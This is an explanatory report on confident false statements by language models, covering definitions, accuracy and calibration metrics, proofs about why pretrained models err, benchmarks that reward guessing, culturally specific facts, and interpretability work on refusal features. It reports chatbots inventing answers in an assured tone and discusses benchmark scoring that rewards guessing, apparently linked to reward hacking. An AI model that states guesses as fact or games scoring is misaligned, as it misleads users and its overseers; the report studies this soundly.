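# Confident False Statements by AI Systems, and Whether They Persist on Culturally Specific Content

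## What counts as a confident falsehood, and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. They can answer questions on almost any subject, but some of their answers are false, and the false ones often sound as fluent and certain as the true ones. Researchers usually call this failure "hallucination". It has become less frequent since the early models, but it still happens.

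In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. None of the chatbots searched the web, and none said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation, as a reliable human assistant would. ChatGPT did add that the meaning depends on context, but this caveat expressed uncertainty only about which meaning the user wanted, without casting doubt on the one it supplied.

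### Errors, lies and hallucinations

A confident falsehood is a false statement given with no sign of doubt. Errors are a broader category that includes any false answer, however hedged. If the correct year is 1913, "Perhaps 1912, but I am not sure" is an error but not a confident falsehood. A reader can identify a confident falsehood from the text and the facts alone, without a theory of what the model believes.

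Lying does require such a theory. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, follows a definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Nothing in the PGGB answers shows that the models had stored the right expansion and gave a different one. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can in some cases use a model's internal states to work out what it assesses to be true, and so distinguish dishonesty from incompetence. In other cases they can't, and "honesty" has no working definition. A lie told without hedging is still a confident falsehood, so the two categories overlap.

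"Hallucination" is the loosest of these words. Early researchers used it for text that departed from a source document, such as a summary containing claims absent from the original. Later authors extended it to factual mistakes, faulty reasoning and even answers that openly express uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations once as answers a model "confidently generates" and once as plausible but false statements. A published hallucination figure may therefore include hedged mistakes, so the reader has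 to check which definition it uses.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to calling a language model's false statements "hallucinations", because a hallucination is a sensory experience, which a model does not have. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false details that a patient produces without recognizing them as false or intending to deceive. The word has since acquired conflicting technical definitions. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, given identical instructions, names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on some runs and a wrong one on others. Kim and colleagues use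 the word for nearly the opposite, a mistake that no rewording of the question corrects. Under their definitions, the sotorasib case would be a "semantic illusion", their other category, because the model sometimes gives the right answer.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue for the term "bullshit" in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that liars and people who hallucinate both have some relation to the truth, whereas a language model is designed to produce human-like text. On this view, the output is at least "soft" bullshit, which involves no intent to mislead. Whether it is also "hard" bullshit, which does involve that intent, depends on whether one is willing to ascribe intentions to the system. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three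 metaphors and ask what anyone would lose by giving them up. Dropping them seems to matter very little for measurement, at least, because a grader can judge whether a statement is false and whether it is hedged without using any of them.

### Three things called confidence

"Confident" is ambiguous, which causes much confusion in this field. In one sense, it refers to the probability a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text and so, indirectly, to each possible answer. Users do not normally see this internal probability. One way to estimate it is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term "intrinsic uncertainty" in this sense. When intrinsic uncertainty is high, the model is likely to give conflicting answers on repeated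 tries.

Stated confidence is an explicit expression of certainty or doubt in the text, such as "I am 90% sure" or "I might be mistaken". The model generates these words in the same way as the rest of its output, and they are not guaranteed to match its internal probability. An assured tone conveys confidence without any such statement. DeepSeek's "Of course!" is one example. Another is a plain declarative sentence, which readers take as a claim to knowledge because it contains no sign of doubt.

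A model's internal confidence does not always match the confidence of its wording. A model may assign similar probabilities to several dates and still state one as fact, and Yona and colleagues report that current models typically express high confidence even when they are internally unsure. A model can also attach a stock disclaimer to an answer it would give every time. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, a test of wording that matches the definition of a confident falsehood. A model can thus produce confident falsehoods while its internal probabilities are low. Better reporting of doubt could help in those cases, but not when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, because there is then no internal doubt to report.

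### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

A model is first pretrained to predict the next "token" (a word or fragment of one) across a very large body of text. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Regular patterns such as spelling and grammar recur constantly, and the model learns them well. But a one-off fact, such as a death date that appears in a single obituary, occurs exactly once in the training data and can't be inferred from patterns elsewhere in the text. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on pretrained models' errors from the share of such facts. Pretraining also tends to produce probabilities that match frequencies fairly well.

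The pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions helpfully. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example replies and on feedback from people or automatic scoring. This stage can teach a model to decline questions, but Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that it also makes the model's probabilities match its accuracy less well and leaves the assistant overconfident. The scores developers use to choose between versions also matter, since most of them give no credit for admitting ignorance.

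With retrieval, a system searches the web or a fixed collection of documents when asked a question, places what it finds alongside the question, and uses it to compose an answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 article on medical uses, explains that this does not change the model's internal parameters. Retrieval can supply a fact that was missing from training, but the system still needs a way to determine when to search and how far to trust the results. Tests with retrieval off measure what the model has stored, while tests with it on measure the whole system, including the quality of the documents, so the two results are not interchangeable.

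### Accuracy, abstention, hallucination rate and calibration

Question tests usually sort answers into a few grades. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses four and illustrates them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, for which the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested precision, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a source, the answer counts as not attempted. This last grade is for abstentions, which are responses that decline to answer, say "I don't know" or ask for more context.

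Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions. Then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, which also include partial answers and abstentions. But Kalai and colleagues, like OpenAI, use the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives a much smaller number.

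Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. A well-calibrated model should be right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers usually calculate it by grouping answers by confidence, measuring the gap in each group, and averaging those gaps weighted by group size.

An invented example shows how far these measures can differ. Two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The guessing model gets 54 wrong, abstains on 6, and states 90% confidence in every answer it gives. The cautious model gets 12 wrong and abstains on 48. It states 90% confidence in 40 of its answers, of which 34 are right, and 50% in the other 12, of which 6 are right. Neither model gives partial answers.

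| Measure | Calculation | Guessing model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 40% | 40% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 6% | 48% |
| Wrong answers, share of all | wrong ÷ all questions | 54% | 12% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 54/60 = 90% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Correctness when attempted | correct ÷ questions answered | 40/94 = 42.6% | 40/52 = 76.9% |
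| F-score | harmonic mean of accuracy and correctness when attempted | 41.2% | 52.6% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | −14 | +28 |
| Calibration error | average gap between stated confidence and share correct | 47.4 points | 3.8 points |

The guessing model's calibration error is 90 minus 42.6, or 47.4 points. The cautious model has a gap of 5 points on 40 answers (90% stated, 85% correct) and no gap on the other 12, which averages to 3.8 points. The two models would tie on a leaderboard that ranked them by accuracy. OpenAI reports a similar case with two of its own models, which had accuracies of 24% and 22% on one test but error rates of 75% and 26%.

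The hallucination rate can rise even as a model makes fewer mistakes, because it is calculated only over the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, and that group shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30, while its successor answers 80 correctly, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 5. The number of wrong answers has halved, but the hallucination rate has risen from 50% to 75%. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the correct answer, but not how often that happens, so any claim about progress over time needs to include accuracy as well.

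A low calibration error also doesn't prove that a model is reliable. If the guessing model had stated 43% confidence on every answer, its calibration error would drop below half a point, but the same 54 answers would still be wrong. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a model that reports 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. How well confidence separates the two is called discrimination, which researchers often score on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which has no calibration error.

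Under the definition above, those 54 answers would not be confident falsehoods if each came with "43% sure" attached, and Kim and colleagues would also exclude them from the hallucination count. Jackson and colleagues would still include them, since they use "not attempted" only when the model gives no answer. Hallucination rates from such tests therefore approximate the rate of confident falsehoods and, if anything, slightly overstate it. The overcount is probably small where the test asks for only a name or number. Jackson and colleagues also tell each model beforehand to answer only if confident, which ordinary users seldom do.

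### Local facts and contested customs

All of these measures assume that somebody knows the right answer, which is only sometimes true for culturally specific content. Such content covers facts, customs, expressions and meanings that belong to a particular community and make no sense without its setting. *Reading between the Lines* (2025), a paper on cross-cultural communication, borrows the related idea of "culture-specific items" from translation studies. These range from foods and materials to emotions and values. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a test of cultural knowledge in eleven languages that includes history and collective memory, beliefs, social norms, forms of expression, and cultural products. They warn that fluency misleads here. A user who gets an idiomatic answer in Thai about mourning customs will tend to assume that the model knows the customs as well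 as the language.

Some of this content consists of local facts with one checkable answer, such as the year of a regional uprising or the name of a garment in a particular ceremony. Chen and colleagues restrict their test to questions about such facts. Each question must have a single short answer that does not change over time, and native speakers draw it from local sources. The fact may be obscure, but a wrong answer is still wrong in the ordinary sense, and every measure in the table applies. The restriction excludes customs that are still changing.

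Other questions have no single answer that holds across a country. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five regions of India about everyday practices and accepted an answer for a region only if at least four of its five participants agreed. The most common gift for new parents was jewelry in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewelry and sweets in the Central region. For harvest festival games, participants from the South named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and those from the Central region named kite flying. On some questions, a region had no agreed answer. "In India, new parents usually receive jewelry" is therefore accurate for some of the country and wrong for the rest. It needs a regional qualification, but a grader whose answer key has a single national answer might well mark it correct without one.

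AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, distinguish culture as a set of facts to recall from culture as something people enact, argue over and change. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, similarly take social context as the starting point for understanding culture. When members of a community disagree about what a ritual means, or two communities both claim a dish, there may be no correct answer. Accuracy and calibration then can't be measured unless the test's designers pick a side. A model can still go wrong by presenting one side's view as settled, which is similar to a confident falsehood. To detect this, a grader has to check whether the answer acknowledges the disagreement and represents each side fairly, which is harder than matching a name or a date.

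## Mathematical arguments for why models guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved results about how often a language model will get a question wrong when it has a single right answer. They published the work as a preprint in September 2025 and in revised form in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. The usual way of scoring models then gives developers a reason to leave the guessing in place.

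Kalai and colleagues deliberately assume error-free training text so they can study causes of error other than the expected one, a model repeating falsehoods it was trained on. Mistakes in real training text should push error rates above the limits they derive.

### How a language model doubles as a truth test

A program that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites sentences from an error-free text. But neither does what pretraining is for, which is to assign sensible probabilities to new text. The proof that models must err therefore concerns models that fit their training text well.

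A finite collection of plausible texts can be divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E), with "I don't know" counted as valid. A pretrained model spreads its probability over the whole collection, and its error rate is the total probability it assigns to errors.

Now imagine a sorting test. A tester draws half the statements from the same source as the training text and half at random from the errors, then asks which are valid. Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

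- error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration. If the last two terms are small, a model makes false statements at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements.

The factor of two comes from comparing the test with the model's own output. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. If the model rejects some true statements, it has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, although the training source does produce them. If the model fits its source overall, the total probability it gives to all low-probability statements should still be about right. The true ones hold little of that total, so most of it has to fall on errors.

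OpenAI's preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading its answers as day and month), but the real date is in autumn. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is right about the 364 false dates but wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the model's sorting error is 1/2. If we leave abstention out, the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

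The term |V|/|E| is small for a question about a date, which has one right answer and many wrong ones. For a true-or-false question, the term is large enough to make the bound useless, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

The miscalibration term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training source that those statements make up. Keeping δ small is a much weaker requirement than ordinary calibration because it involves only one threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave the above-threshold statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, and a flexible enough model will learn to make that adjustment.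 The preprint also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

The same term, δ, explains how a program that always says "I don't know" is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, this program puts all its probability on a response that never occurs there, so its δ is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. A model can therefore avoid the theorem's minimum error rate by fitting its training text badly, and post-training should teach it to do so when it lacks an answer.

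The proof applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time or uses the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. It also covers errors that missing facts don't cause. Language models of the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" they had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and on a balanced pair of such sentences they had to be wrong at least half the time. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models handling text in multi-letter chunks. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

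### Facts that appear once, and facts that never appear

For facts that follow no pattern, the sorting error depends on how many of them the model has never seen. Nobody can count those directly, but they can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. If one mention is removed at random from a large sample of mentions of facts, its fact will be missing from the rest of the sample exactly when that was the fact's only mention. The share of mentions whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next mention will concern a fact absent from the sample.

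Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with a simple observation about unseen facts. If the training text doesn't contain an answer, nothing in the trained model can depend on it, so one may as well imagine that somebody picks the right answer at random after training ends. On these facts the model sorts no better than a coin toss. Doubling that error of one half gives an error rate in writing of about 100% on unseen facts, and so an overall rate of at least roughly the one-off share. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version without user questions or abstentions. The newer theorem includes both. With at least 99% probability:

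- error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of mentions in the training text, *s* is the number of one-off facts divided by *N*, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The √*N* term allows for chance variation in the sample. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This paraphrases the formula slightly loosely, because the formula divides by the number of mentions, not the number of people.

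A hypothetical archive of local history shows the difference. It gives the day and month of every event it records, such as the opening of a village bridge or the start of a strike.

| Events | Distinct events | Mentions of each | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Minor | 500,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Obscure | 3,000,000 | 1 | 3,000,000 |

About 86% of the events appear only once, but they account for 3 million of 10 million mentions, so *s* is 30%. The correction for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.5 points, and the correction for sampling is 4.2 points. Subtracting both from *s* shows that a perfectly calibrated model's error rate must be at least 25.3%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 30.3%. If events that appear only once made up just 500,000 of the 10 million mentions, the lower limit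 would fall to 0.3%.

In theory, these errors fall on events that the archive never mentions, and the one-offs only indicate how many of those there are. A model with perfect memory would get all the obscure events in the table right, even after a single mention. Real models also lose or distort some of the information in the archive, which adds errors, even on facts that are mentioned often. For example, book and article references usually appear in many places, so the one-off share should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

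Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem either. In the supplementary proofs by Kalai and colleagues, the calibrated model that comes close to the limit abstains on each question exactly as often as people do in the training text. That rate has little to do with whether the training text contains the answer.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of one-off facts. They then deliberately worsened calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results fit the theorem, but the training set had only about 5,000 examples, so the simulations don't show how large the effect is in a commercial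 model.

### From birthdays to local culture

Kalai and colleagues mention obituaries and town meeting notes as likely sources of facts that appear only once in the training text, but they do not discuss cultures or languages. It is natural to infer that their result also bears on culturally specific content. If a community rarely appears in the training text, a larger share of its facts will probably be recorded once or not at all, so a pretrained model should make more errors about it.

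The argument depends on how often people write something down, which can differ greatly from how many people know it. Every household in a valley may know which song opens the harvest, while the training text describes it once or not at all. The theorem also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as mentions in the training text. In the invented archive, the average error rate is 30%, but a user who asks only about famous events would see almost no errors, and one who asks only about a village missing from the archive would get wrong answers almost every time.

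One limit of this inference is that the theorem covers only arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates a distinction by Kalai and Vempala between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. For example, the date of a festival in a given year may follow from a lunar calendar, so a model that has learned the calendar could work out the date without having seen it. The name of a particular dance is more likely to be arbitrary. A model may therefore make fewer errors about a poorly documented culture than the culture's one-off share suggests, if much of what people ask about it follows from wider patterns.

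The proof is also weakest for small language communities, where the inference would be most interesting. Suppose the training text contains only 100,000 mentions of such a community's local dates, and 30% of them are one-offs. The sampling correction is then 33 percentage points, which is more than the one-off share, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This limit of the proof doesn't imply that the model does better on small communities. Measured error rates on local facts, covered later in this report, are better evidence.

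Finally, the theorem assumes that every statement is either valid or an error. OpenAI's preprint acknowledges that some answers depend on context missing from the question, such as whether a user asking about "phones" means mobile phones or landlines. Similarly, answers about the gift customs in India described earlier depend on the region. When the meaning of a ritual is disputed, statements about that meaning can't be classified as valid or wrong, so the theorem doesn't apply.

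### Why guessing pays

The argument so far covers only pretrained models. Post-training could in principle remove these errors by teaching a model to abstain when it has no good answer. Kalai and colleagues agree that many techniques have reduced the errors, and they attribute those that remain to how developers score their models.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever *q* is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. This holds whatever the model knows, and even if it can search the web, since a search sometimes fails to find the answer.

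A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average. This is above zero only if *q*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds:

- *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The table gives the average score for answering at two levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 80% likely to be right |
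|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A tester can create the same incentive by giving *t* points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Because the Omniscience Index corresponds to a penalty of 1, it distinguished the guessing model from the cautious one in the earlier example, while accuracy could not.

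Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, drawn from four leaderboards in mid-2025, to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine give no credit for abstaining. They include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

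Kalai and colleagues examined only ten benchmarks and chose them for their influence, so the count can't be generalized to all tests. HELM, the project behind one of the four leaderboards, also runs tests on which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer, but its main leaderboard doesn't include them. The count does support the narrower claim that the scores developers advertised most often in 2025 gave them no reason to train models to abstain.

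The effect on rankings is clearest in two OpenAI models. Kalai and colleagues ran each model twice on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One run used the usual wording, and the other added a statement that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Usual wording | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
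| GPT-5-mini | Usual wording | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Under the usual wording, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only about 0.08 points per error would reverse the order. OpenAI's figures for the same two models, given earlier, differ slightly but show the same pattern.

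In the lower half of the table, where both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score under the usual wording came from abstaining more often. It also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction to guess turned abstentions into answers on about 62% of the questions, but raised the share of right answers by less than 6 percentage points. Its guesses on those questions were therefore right only about one time in eleven, compared with more than four times in ten on the questions it had answered without that instruction.

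None of this proves that scoring caused o4-mini to guess. The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximize its score, and the comparison shows that a cautious model can score lower than one that guesses. Neither shows whether developers' choices passed that incentive on to the model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. GPT-5-mini also shows that a developer can release a cautious model while the popular benchmarks still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, and their trial of this on four models is covered with the other technical remedies.

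### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) takes a different approach, arguing that no improvement in training or scoring could ever eliminate hallucination. It uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Given any list of models that a computer could generate and a numbered list of all possible questions, one can define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. In a stronger version, the right answer to question n differs from the answers that models 1 through n all give to it, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

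The proof is valid, but its assumptions are far from ordinary use. It defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' outputs, whereas real facts, such as the date of a village festival, don't depend on what a model says. It also allows exactly one correct output per question and counts any other output as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues give more natural examples, such as listing every string of a given length, which takes more time than a model has once the length grows, but a model could still reply that the task is too long.

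Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely in use. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. If a model fails on every question after the twentieth, it fails on infinitely many questions, but fewer than one user in a million asks any of them. The paper proves that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even in the setting that Xu and colleagues describe.

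The program in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorizes the questions and answers in its training data and returns a blank for everything else. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and the researchers don't recommend it for practical use. Their result refutes the claim that computability theory explains the errors of current chatbots, but it gives no estimate of how rare those errors could become.

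Kalai and colleagues reply more briefly that a model can abstain. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to anything else. This system never hallucinates, so hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that fit their training text. Xu and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge, for instance from a search engine. They maintain only that a model that answers some questions beyond its training data will be wrong in some possible world.

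The remaining dispute is about how often a useful model has to attempt an answer. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) agrees that "I don't know" should not count as a wrong answer but doesn't accept abstention as a general solution. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never seen that problem. Any system that generalizes will sometimes do so wrongly, because the future may not resemble its past experience. Xu adds that a second model trained to catch the errors would have the same weakness.

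This seems right, but it applies to all errors, including hedged ones. A model that is sometimes wrong can still avoid confident falsehoods if it recognizes when it might be wrong. These proofs don't rule that out, but they also don't show that a broadly useful model can do it every time.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the incentive argument on different grounds, holding that hallucination is a structural consequence of the transformer, that incentives affect only its outward expression, and that only additions to the architecture can eliminate it. This objection only partly applies, because Kalai and colleagues also trace the origin of the errors to pretraining and use incentives to explain why they persist. Outward expression also matters here, because a model that says "I don't know" instead of making a bad guess avoids a confident falsehood, even if its internal workings haven't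 changed.

### The missing explanation for the assured tone

The incentive argument explains why a model would answer instead of abstaining, and why its guesses are so specific. In the preprint's example, "September 30" can earn a point on a question about a date, while "sometime in autumn" can't. But the argument doesn't explain why the guess comes without a hedge. A grader who checks only the date would give "probably September 30" and "September 30" the same score, so a model could guess on every question and still tell the reader each time that it was unsure.

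The theorem about pretraining also has no category for a guess that the model labels as a guess. It sorts responses into valid statements, errors and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues call this three-way division deliberately simple and say that evaluations should also handle phrases such as "I would guess".

Models may state guesses confidently partly because of the text they are trained on. An obituary gives a date of death as a plain fact because its writer knew the date. A model that imitates obituaries will probably state a made-up date the same way. Post-training may then strengthen this habit. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the automatic scorers that developers train on those ratings inherit the preference. Testing this claim about human preferences requires experiments rather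 than theorems.

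## Experiments inside models: what they register about their own ignorance

A language model might state a guess as fact because nothing inside it distinguishes the two, or because something does but doesn't affect the wording. Researchers can investigate this because a model's internal activity is made up of numbers, which they can read and change while the model runs. They look for patterns in these numbers that correlate with some property of the input, such as whether a name belongs to a real person. Then they strengthen or suppress a pattern, a technique called steering, to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the pattern helps cause the answer rather than just accompanying it.

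### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it supplied "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When they asked it the same question as a chat assistant, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. Post-training had evidently added something that stops the model from guessing.

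To find it, they built a simplified stand-in for the model out of "features", components that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced which features influenced the reply. One group, labeled "can't answer", promotes the apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so refusal is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

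Steering experiments supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inactive for Batson. Strongly suppressing these features made the model refuse the Karpathy question, and activating them for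 Batson made it invent an answer.

These are a few examples from one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. They also had to make their interventions much stronger than the model's natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

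In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked open models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, a family of Google models, they found one pattern that responds almost only to known names and another that responds almost only to unknown ones, including slightly altered real names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing it from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

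The patterns came from the pretrained model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to reuse a distinction the model has already learned. The patterns also affect recall. Some components of the model retrieve facts about a name from the name's internal representation, and they draw on that representation less when the name is unfamiliar. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern had the same effect, even for known names.

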